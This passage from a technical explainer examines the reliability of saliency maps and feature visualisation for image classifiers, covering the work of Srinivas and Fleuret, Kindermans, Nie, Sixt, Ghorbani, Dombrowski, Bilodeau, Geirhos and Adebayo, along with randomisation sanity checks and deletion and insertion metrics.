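Here $g$ cancels because the probabilities add up to 1. The result in the example is $(0.54, -0.27)$, the same pattern at a smaller scale.

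Both remedies change the question from "Why husky?" to "Why husky rather than another class?" The gradient of the log-probability also shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more confident. Rescaling the map can restore the pattern, but Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small irregularities left over from training can then dominate the map.

The remedies also do not help if two networks' probabilities are almost the same rather than identical. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a fine ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 1{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but a derivative can change by as much as 1.

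Experiments haven't settled whether raw scores or probabilities work better in practice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods and Integrated Gradients located the relevant region better with raw scores, while CAM methods tended to do better with probabilities.

### Score gradients as a model of the data

If $g$ could be anything, it is puzzling that the score gradients of ordinary networks have any recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also describe, roughly, what images of each class look like. One can read them as a probability distribution over images and classes together:

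$$p(x, c) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the total equal 1. Working out the probability of a class given the image returns the usual softmax. If all classes are equally common, then $\nabla S_c(x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid c)$, which is the direction that makes the image more typical of the class under this implicit model. A saliency map for "husky" might then mark what makes the photograph a typical picture of a husky, including features that huskies share with every other dog.

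To test the idea, they trained versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One had an extra training term that improved the match between the implicit model and real images, and another had a term that worsened it. They then ran gradient ascent from random inputs and had a separate classifier label the results. It recognised 59% of the pictures from the ordinary network, 73% from the network with the improved match and 16% from the one with the worsened match.

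The saliency maps also improved. The improved network's gradients were better than the ordinary network's own at finding pixels that the ordinary network could do without. However, a third version, with only a penalty on the size of the gradient, did best on the generated pictures, at 80%. The experiments therefore support a link between the implicit model and legible gradients, but they don't separate it from the effect of smoother scores. The improved network was also less accurate, at 72% against 78%.

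The same argument applies to class visualisation. Maximising a score finds a peak of the implicit model, and adding $g$ can move that peak without changing any classification. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that such pictures may be of limited use for explaining how a network tells classes apart. Maximising the log-probability avoids the problem, although probabilities tend to give poorer pictures. The argument does not apply to pictures of hidden units, because no softmax cancels a function added to a hidden unit.

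### The choice of zero

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found another change that affects some maps without affecting the classification. Add a fixed set of values $m$ to every image, and subtract $w^T m$ from the bias $b$ of each first-layer unit with weights $w$. The two changes cancel:

$$w^T(x + m) + (b - w^T m) = w^T x + b.$$

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable saliency map should also stay the same, a requirement they call input invariance.

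The network from the first section, with $h = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ and $S = 3h$, shows the effect. The second column of the table uses −1 for black and 0 for white, instead of 0 and 1.

| | Pixels from 0 to 1 | Pixels from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Hidden unit | ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) |
| Score | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Gradient | (6, −3) | (6, −3) |
| Gradient times input | (6, −1.5) | (0, 1.5) |
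| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (6, −1.5) | (0, 1.5) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (6, −1.5) | (6, −1.5) |

With gradient times input, the first pixel goes from most important to irrelevant, and the second changes sign. Kindermans and colleagues saw the same effect in a network for handwritten digits. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps under both codings. The maps changed for gradient times input, for Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the layers and divides it among each unit's inputs. SmoothGrad's maps changed only when those of the method it was averaging did.

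A black baseline helped only when the shift was uniform. With a checkerboard pattern added to every image, Integrated Gradients failed with every baseline tested. But the formula shows that Integrated Gradients passes for any fixed shift if the baseline shifts with the images, since neither $x - x'$ nor the gradients along the line then change. The result therefore shows that zero is not a neutral baseline more than it shows a fault in Integrated Gradients, since zero means black in one column of the table and white in the other. Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes an attribution should state the baseline and the other choices that define the attribution.

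The plain gradient passes this test but depends on preprocessing in another way. Doubling the values in the red channel and halving the matching weights halves the derivatives for red but doesn't change how the network classifies images. Gradient times input also stays the same.

### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the photograph

Guided Backpropagation also passes the shift test, but it has a more serious problem. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed a small convolutional network with random weights. Because this network has learned nothing, its maps should contain no meaningful pattern. They proved that, as the number of filters grows, the plain gradient becomes random noise, but the Guided Backpropagation map approaches the input photograph, whichever class score it is computed from.

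Guided Backpropagation adds up only the filters that responded positively to a patch of the image and have a positive connection to the class score. Random filters point in all directions, but those that respond positively to the patch all have a positive component in its direction. Their components perpendicular to the patch cancel in the sum, so the sum points in the direction of the patch.

Take a patch with the pixels $(1, 0)$ and the filters $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Each filter belongs to two units, one connected to the class score with a weight of +1 and one with a weight of −1. Only the first two filters respond positively. Guided Backpropagation keeps their +1 units and gives

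$$(1, 1) + (1, -1) = (2, 0),$$

a brighter copy of the patch. The plain gradient includes the −1 units as well, and the total is zero. DeconvNet adds up all four filters with a weight of +1, whether or not they responded, and also gets zero. With random weights, the plain gradient and DeconvNet give noise instead of exact zeros.

Convolutional networks suit this kind of copying because their filters are small. A good copy needs more filters when each filter has more weights, and Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand are needed for colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels. In a network where every hidden unit receives the whole image, 70,000 hidden units gave a worse copy than 64 filters did in a convolutional network. Nie and colleagues also showed that max pooling makes DeconvNet behave much like Guided Backpropagation, because pooling mostly selects units that responded.

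For trained networks, the argument is less formal. Trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so only part of the photograph appears in the map. This selection depends very little on the class, although it looks like an explanation because it leaves a clean drawing of the object. On 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The two maps differed far more with the plain gradient than with Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights.

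They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, while the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. This is weaker evidence, because a plain gradient map can change just as much when the label stays the same.

### Why some rules ignore the later layers

LRP and several related methods fail for a different reason. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) focuses on a rule that divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Under this rule, passing relevance back through one layer means multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries, so passing it back through the whole network means multiplying it by the product of many such matrices.

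Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. Suppose each layer has the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If one map starts from class 1, as $(1, 0)$, and another from class 2, as $(0, 1)$, they are almost the same after five layers, at about $(0.505, 0.495)$ and $(0.495, 0.505)$. Changing the last layers can then do little more than rescale the map, even though the network chooses between classes in the last layer. Normalising the map for display removes the rescaling too.

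Negative entries can prevent this convergence. For example, the matrix with rows $(0.7, -0.7)$ and $(0.7, 0.7)$ keeps the two vectors at right angles through any number of layers. Plain gradients contain both signs, so they avoid the problem, as do methods that average them, such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT avoids it because its positive and negative contributions influence each other as they pass back through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

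To measure the effect, they replaced the signal at the last layer with random vectors and compared the resulting directions at earlier layers. For nearly all the modified rules they tested on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and a version of LRP equivalent to gradient times input in ordinary ReLU networks. One LRP setting with large negative weights converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy.

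The proof doesn't cover every rule that failed. For PatternAttribution, a method that weights the backward signal by patterns in the data, the evidence is partly empirical. Guided Backpropagation isn't a chain of fixed matrices, because it applies a ReLU to the backward signal. In convolutional layers, convergence can also be local, with each position converging to its own direction. Newer versions of LRP use a different rule in the last layers, and their maps respond to the class. On VGG-16, though, changing the class mostly made whole areas brighter or darker and did not bring out different details.

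Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the fault because photographs in the standard datasets usually contain one main object, so a map of that object looks right for any class. They add that the fault may matter less in tasks where simple local features are enough, which may include detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

### Curvature

Plain gradients keep the information from the later layers, but they can change abruptly from one image to the next. If an image $x$ changes by a small amount $\delta$, then

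$$\nabla S(x + \delta) \approx \nabla S(x) + H\delta,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives $\partial^2 S / \partial x_i \partial x_j$. For a linear classifier, $H = 0$. In a deep network, the second term can be large even if $\delta$ barely affects the score.

In the extreme case of $S = \max(x_1, x_2)$, a small change in the input can move the saliency map entirely from one pixel to the other. The gradient is $(1, 0)$ at $(0.51, 0.49)$ and $(0, 1)$ at $(0.49, 0.51)$, although the score is 0.51 at both points. The gradient of a ReLU network also changes in jumps. The network's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and its gradient changes only at the kinks where a unit switches on or off.

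Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, explain why large images make matters worse. They consider the score $S = q(w^T x)$, where $q$ is a curved function. If every pixel changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the gradient changes in relative terms by

$$\frac{q''(w^T x)}{q'(w^T x)}\, \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

With equal weights whose squares add up to 1, the sum is the square root of the number of inputs, or about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. In this simple model, however, every derivative changes by the same factor, so the map looks the same after rescaling. The map's pattern can change only if the network combines several curved units, as any deep network does.

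Ghorbani and colleagues measured the effect on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network had classified correctly. They changed every pixel value at random by plus or minus 8 and compared the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after. On average, fewer than 30% were the same for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, even though the label didn't change. But random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, so the low overlap mostly reflects changes in fine detail. Changes designed to disturb the map had a much larger effect, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to disturb.

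They point out that each map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at its own image, and that the maps differ because this sensitivity differs between two images that look the same. The result is therefore not evidence that gradient maps are unfaithful, but it is a reason not to read one map as an explanation for a whole class of similar pictures.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, put a limit on the change for networks that use softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

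$$\text{softplus}_\beta(u) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta u}\right).$$

A large $\beta$ gives nearly the sharp corner of a ReLU, and a small one gives a gentle bend. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient rescaled to length 1. For two nearby images $p$ and $q$ with the same score,

$$\lVert n(p) - n(q) \rVert \le \beta\, C\, d(p, q),$$

where $C$ depends on the weights and $d(p, q)$ is the length of the shortest route between the images along which the score stays constant. The theorem assumes that the gradient doesn't come too close to zero in that area. The route can also be much longer than the straight line, so the bound still allows very different maps for images that look alike.

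Because the bound is proportional to $\beta$, Dombrowski and colleagues suggest computing the map with the trained weights unchanged but every ReLU replaced by a softplus with $\beta$ around 1. For the maximum of two pixels, written as $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, this gives the gradients $(0.505, 0.495)$ and $(0.495, 0.505)$ at the two images, so the map hardly changes.

"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" (Dombrowski et al., 2019) proves that, for a network with a single layer, replacing ReLU with softplus gives the same saliency map as SmoothGrad averaged over infinitely many noisy copies of the image, with noise whose distribution is close to normal. In deeper networks, the two methods only gave maps that looked similar. Both made it harder to manipulate a map by altering the image, but softplus needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to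 50.

Smoothing makes the map stable but also changes the function it describes, which a comparison of maps doesn't show. In the two-pixel example, the smoothed function gives a score of about 1.19 instead of 0.51. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) avoids this mismatch by training with softplus from the start, together with weight decay and a penalty on curvature. The resulting maps were more stable and described the network that made the predictions.

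### Attributions that add up

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that completeness makes a linear attribution method less informative about how a model behaves near the input. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference in score between the input and the baseline. When the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients is both complete and linear, as is SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over the different sets of features that could already be present.

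A single pixel is enough to see the main idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the pixel's value 1, and compare

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method assigns the pixel exactly 1. But a slight change in the pixel's brightness has opposite effects on the two functions, so the attribution can't show whether raising the pixel would raise the score. Similar pairs can be constructed for nearly any question about behaviour close to the input, because the function can bend anywhere between the baseline and the input.

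The theorem expresses this in terms of a test that looks only at the attribution and decides between two descriptions of the model, such as "rising" and "falling". Its specificity is the worst-case chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and its sensitivity is the worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true. For any complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

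Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both and reaches this limit. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question and that the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent. It applies only to complete and linear methods and to questions about behaviour near the input, so it is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says that no attribution method can satisfy a few reasonable requirements at once.

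The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient's values don't add up to a difference in score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. How small the change must be depends on the model, in particular on its curvature.

Worst cases may be rare among trained networks, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images and changed the values of single pixels by up to 10% of their range. One task was to predict whether raising or lowering a pixel would increase the output more, and the other was to pick out the pixels to which the output was unusually sensitive. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad all did about as well as guessing. On tabular data, such as credit records, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad were sometimes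 much better than chance. The image results give little support for relying on these methods when acting on single pixels. The experiments didn't test larger regions, although the theorem extends to groups of features.

Their advice is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model repeatedly. For instance, does a change of up to 5% in a pixel ever move the output by more than 0.01? Suppose the output can change no faster than $L$ times the change in the input, and let $\delta$ be the largest change to the pixel and $\varepsilon$ the effect to detect. Trying $n$ random changes never gives a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability of at least

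$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five evaluations give 92% certainty. For ten pixels that may change together, such as part of a watermark, the same certainty takes roughly 20,000 evaluations, and this number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The method is therefore practical for checking a specific suspicion but not for searching a whole photograph.

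### Maxima and the rest of the function

Feature visualisation has a similar limitation, because it finds only where a function is highest. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) considers an ideal version that returns the images that activate a unit most and least, along with both activation values. It then examines how well someone could predict the unit's activation on any other image from this information.

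Guessing halfway between a unit's maximum and minimum activation is never wrong by more than half the range between them. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other way of using the visualisation guarantees a smaller error. For every unit, there is another with its highest and lowest activations on the same images, for which the prediction is off by at least half the range on some image. This is true even if we know that the unit belongs to a trained neural network, or that its activation only ever rises as pixels get brighter. In these cases, the visualisation isn't even enough to determine with certainty whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

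Two linear functions of two pixels, each between 0 and 1, show how much one would have to know:

$$f = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad f' = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2.$$

The functions $f$ and $f'$ both have their maximum of 1 at $(1, 1)$ and their minimum of 0 at $(0, 0)$, so their visualisations are identical. But $f$ is 0.9 at $(1, 0)$, while $f'$ is 0.1. A saliency map would distinguish them, because their gradients are $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$. Geirhos and colleagues list ten kinds of function. The visualisation is enough for all their prediction tasks with only two of these kinds, constant functions and linear functions of a single input. Knowing that a function changes very slowly also helps with the coarsest task.

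The theorem sets a demanding standard because it requires accurate predictions on every possible image, including static, whereas most users care about photographs. Users also look at several optimised pictures together with real examples, and *Feature Visualization* warned that the method alone would never give a satisfactory understanding. The theorem rules out a guarantee for unknown networks, but an optimised picture can still suggest a correct hypothesis.

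An experiment on an ordinary GoogLeNet gives a more practical reason for caution. Geirhos and colleagues optimised images for the class scores and compared the activations these images produced in every layer with the activations from photographs of the same class. On a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of one class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, the optimised images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. The similarity rose only in the last third.

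Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images don't explain how the network processes photographs, because it processes the two along different paths. Some difference is expected in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, but the gap continued into layers that respond to object parts. The evidence comes from one network, one visualisation method and the final class scores, so it may not apply to pictures of hidden units or to newer methods. VITAL might do better on this comparison partly because it copies the activation statistics of real images.

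"Don't Trust Your Eyes" shows that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations show unrelated patterns while its accuracy hardly changes. The paper recommends using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and checking any new visualisation method by comparing activations layer by layer. For the longer term, it suggests developing networks with a simpler, known structure, for which visualisations could be guaranteed to be reliable.

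## Experiments that randomise the network or remove pixels

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a large classifier's decision, so experimenters cannot check a saliency map against it. Instead, they test the map by changing the network or the image. Replacing the network's learned weights with random ones should change the map, and removing the pixels that the map ranks highest should lower the class score.

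### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that a map cannot help anyone debug a network if it stays the same when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. They called their experiments sanity checks, meaning tests a method must pass before anyone treats its output as a description of the model.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a network's layers one after another, starting with the last and working back to the first. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages and erased everything the network had learned. At every stage, the paper recomputed the map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map. It also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact, with similar results, and ran the tests on small networks for handwritten digits and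 pictures of clothing.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with several measures. Rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by value and compares the two orders, giving 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. They calculated it with and without the signs of the values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern.

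| Method | Effect of randomising the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The map changed substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed substantially | Pass |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | The object stayed visible, but the signs changed | Mixed |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changed | Fail |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, so it inherits Guided Backpropagation's failure. That failure fits the proof by Nie and colleagues that Guided Backpropagation largely copies the photograph. SmoothGrad passed, although the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that its map turned into a noisy picture of edges rather than pure noise.

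Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave mixed results. In their saliency maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomisation. SSIM and the rank correlation ignoring signs also stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Multiplying the gradient by the input can make the maps from a trained network and a random one look alike. For example, a row of four pixels from a handwritten digit might be $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, with gradient $(0.3, -0.5, 0.8, -0.6)$ in the trained network and $(-0.7, 0.2, -0.5, 0.9)$ in the random one. Multiplying by the input gives $(0, 0, 0.8, -0.6)$ and $(0, 0, -0.5, 0.9)$. If the signs are dropped, both maps show a bright stroke on a black background, even though each stroke pixel counts for the class in one map and against it in the other.

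Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues tested this explanation in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) by leaving out the multiplication. Without it, Integrated Gradients gave maps that looked random from about the third stage onwards, and their SSIM with the original was roughly half that of the usual version. For a language model that classified film reviews, both versions changed when the weights did. In that test, the researchers had summed each word's values across the numbers that represent it, so positive and negative values could cancel. They recommend looking at maps with and without the multiplication.

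Without the multiplication by the difference between input and baseline, Integrated Gradients shows average sensitivity along the path from the baseline, and its values no longer add up to the change in the class score. With the multiplication, some of the picture can reasonably remain visible after the weights are randomised, because a pixel that equals its baseline value contributes nothing to the difference in score, whatever the weights are. If the baseline is black, a black background should therefore stay black. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that Integrated Gradients passes the randomisation test if the comparison keeps the signs of the values.

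### Training on shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues also tested the maps on networks that had learned something, but nothing about the true labels. They shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing images and trained networks until the networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. The networks could do this only by memorising individual images, and they did no better than chance on new images.

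If a method produced the same map whether a network was trained on real or shuffled diagnoses, the map could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis. When digit labels were shuffled, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's became more fragmented. Guided Backpropagation's maps also changed, but still gave positive importance to most of the digit. The digit also remained visible with Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, so an analyst could easily mistake their maps of the network that had memorised shuffled labels for genuine explanations.

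### Why some maps look like edge detection

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a classifier or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found a striking resemblance, especially for Guided Backpropagation. The edges also fell on parts of the objects that looked relevant to the class. A person who expects the network to use a bird's outline could therefore mistake the edge detector's output for an explanation of the classification.

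"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" traces some of the resemblance between saliency maps and the output of an edge detector to the architecture of convolutional networks. Consider a network that slides one filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby units are on. In a flat area all the units are in the same state, so the gradient is constant there. At an edge the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient.

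Suppose a filter with the arbitrary weights $(1, -2, 0.5)$ is applied to the pixel row $(1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3)$. The filter gives $1 - 2 + 0.5 = -0.5$ in the dark area and $3 - 6 + 1.5 = -1.5$ in the bright area, so the ReLU outputs zero in both. The sum is positive only at the fourth pixel, just before the step, where it is $1 - 2 + 1.5 = 0.5$. The gradient with respect to the pixels is therefore $(0, 0, 1, -2, 0.5, 0, 0, 0)$, which marks the edge even though the weights are untrained.

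The plain gradient passed the tests on deeper networks. Nie and colleagues proved that the gradient approaches noise in a deep network with random weights, so the edges in the map fade. Adebayo and colleagues add that a map unaffected by the weights may still carry information about the architecture. Such a map is useful only to someone who thinks the architecture alone can explain the result.

### Whether the task decides the result

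Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the standard datasets make trained and randomised networks likely to produce similar maps, whatever the saliency method. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network should use the digit and a random one also responds to it. The two maps may therefore agree because of the picture rather than because of a fault in the saliency method.

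Researchers designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what a network with random weights responds to. In one, they erased the bottom half of every second digit and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the added shape and a second to name the digit. They also placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the picture in one group of five classes, so the network had to learn to ignore the other picture.

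Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. When the network had random weights, the map covered both the espresso and the baboon. After training brought the network's accuracy on new pairs to about 77%, the map covered only the espresso. The plain gradient behaved the same way.

The evidence is only example maps, but it refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the weights. It is consistent with Nie and colleagues' analysis, because a network's filters can learn not to respond to the baboon even if the map is almost the same for every class. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the sanity check is a weak requirement, because both methods pass it when the task is suitable.

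### Noise improves the score

Binder and colleagues found that randomisation tests and removal tests ranked the methods differently. They blurred the regions that each map ranked highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tracked the class probability in three networks. Blurring the regions chosen by Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the probability much more effectively than blurring those chosen by the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although those last three methods had done better in the randomisation test.

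The blurring may explain part of this. It changes textured regions a lot and flat ones hardly at all, so a map that favours edges has an advantage. Testing an edge detector the same way would show how large that advantage is.

Binder and colleagues looked for the cause in the randomisation test instead, starting with SSIM. For two patches $A$ and $B$ at the same position in the two maps, one factor of the index is

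$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Unrelated patches have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor almost zero. A method that drew fresh random noise for each network would therefore get a nearly perfect result without containing any information about either network.

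Ordinary gradient maps are partly noisy, which also makes them appear more sensitive to the weights than their meaningful part is. Suppose a map consists of a meaningful pattern with variance 1, which survives randomisation completely, and noise with variance 9, which changes completely. The covariance between the two maps is 1 and each has a variance of 10, so the factor, twice the covariance divided by the sum of the variances, is about $2/20 = 0.1$. Without the noise it would be 1, because the pattern didn't change.

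### How much a faithful map should change

Their other objection is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, no higher layer can, whatever its weights. A faithful map must then give the pixel a low value both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, LRP maps still marked the outlines of objects such as a fish and a golf flag, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed dark. Those areas were also dark in a map of the unchanged twelfth layer.

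Strong activations also tend to remain important. Compare two equally large groups of activations in the last untouched layer, one with values at least five times those of the other. A unit above them receives random weights, centred on zero. If the strong group's total contribution to that unit is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan 5}{\pi} \approx 6\%.$$

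If the two groups had equal activations, the figure would be 25%. So the brightest regions of a map will often stay the same after randomisation, even for a method that follows the computation exactly.

Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer and add them back afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores still correlated strongly with the originals. If a network behaves almost as before, a faithful map should change little, but it would score worse on the test for that reason.

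These arguments weaken any ranking of methods by how much their maps change. They do less to defend a method whose map stays the same after every layer has been given random weights, because no learned layer is left to explain the similarity. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the parameters should affect an explanation, but they would use the test only to check whether it does, not to compare methods that pass. They also suggest that randomising from the bottom layer up could be more informative, because it removes the strong activations at their source.

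### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, randomises the network's layers from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, which removes some of the noise that favours gradient methods. With averaging, the gradient methods' maps became more similar before and after randomisation, so their results got worse, while Guided Backpropagation's results hardly changed.

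Averaging over 50 copies only slightly reduced the largest gap in SSIM between methods, from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise this removed therefore accounts for about a tenth of the gap, although some noise may remain.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of a map into bins and calculates the entropy

$$\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

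where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. Entropy is low if most pixels have similar values and high if the values spread evenly over the bins. The test score is the relative increase in entropy after all the weights have become random. For example, a map with 90% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in another has an entropy of 0.33. If randomisation divides the pixels equally between the two bins, the entropy rises to 0.69, and the score is about 1.1.

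Efficient MPRT ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the ranking by Adebayo and colleagues. But the test measures entropy, which doesn't depend on where the values are in a map, so shuffling all the pixels wouldn't change the entropy. A map that is noisy from the start also has less room for its entropy to rise. The new ranking is therefore no more decisive than the old one. Hedström and colleagues included maps of random values as a control, and in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below these.

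They also measured how reliable the tests were. A reliable test should give stable results when the image or the weights change slightly, and different results when they change drastically. On a scale up to 1, the new versions scored between 0.53 and 0.74 across 16 combinations of data, network and methods. In every combination, at least one new version scored higher than the original test, though in one case by only 0.001.

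### A yes-or-no test

The maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree with the weights, so all the methods passed if any change counts as a pass. Passing proves little by itself. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and displayed the noise as a map would also pass, even though its maps would explain nothing about the network. A pass also doesn't show that a map would change if the user asked about another class, or that the highlighted pixels affect the score.

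Failing a randomisation test is more informative than passing it, at least if randomising the network should change the map for the task used. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) tested ten CAM methods on a network that classifies brain scans. The first stage randomised only the network's final classifier and compared 60 maps with the originals by rank correlation, ignoring its sign. The correlation was 0.330 for Grad-CAM and 0.265 for HiResCAM, but 0.920 for LayerCAM and 1.000 for Eigen-CAM. Eigen-CAM shows the main pattern in a layer's activations and doesn't use the class score, so replacing the classifier above that layer cannot change its map.

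LayerCAM's result is more troubling because its maps look good. Of the eight existing methods compared, it most often placed its brightest point inside the tumour, in 31% of the scans, against 20% for Grad-CAM. Yet its maps barely changed when the network could no longer classify anything. At deeper stages, the results for most methods varied more between random draws than between methods, and the researchers did not rank the methods from them.

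### Deletion and insertion

Removal tests leave the trained network unchanged and alter the image. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most common removal tests, deletion and insertion, in 2018. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important and records the class probability after each step. If the map is right about which pixels matter, the probability should fall quickly. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly.

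Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the scores as averages over all $N$ steps:

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} P_c\big(I_{\text{del}}^{(k)}\big), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} P_c\big(I_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}\big).$$

$I_{\text{del}}^{(k)}$ is the photograph without the $k$ pixels that the saliency map ranks highest, and $I_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}$ is the empty image with only those pixels restored. Each score is the area under the curve of the class probability as $k$ increases. A better map has a lower deletion score and a higher insertion score. Suppose an image has four regions, which are removed one at a time. If one map's order lowers the probability to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, its deletion score is the average, 0.2. A map whose order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 has a worse score of 0.475.

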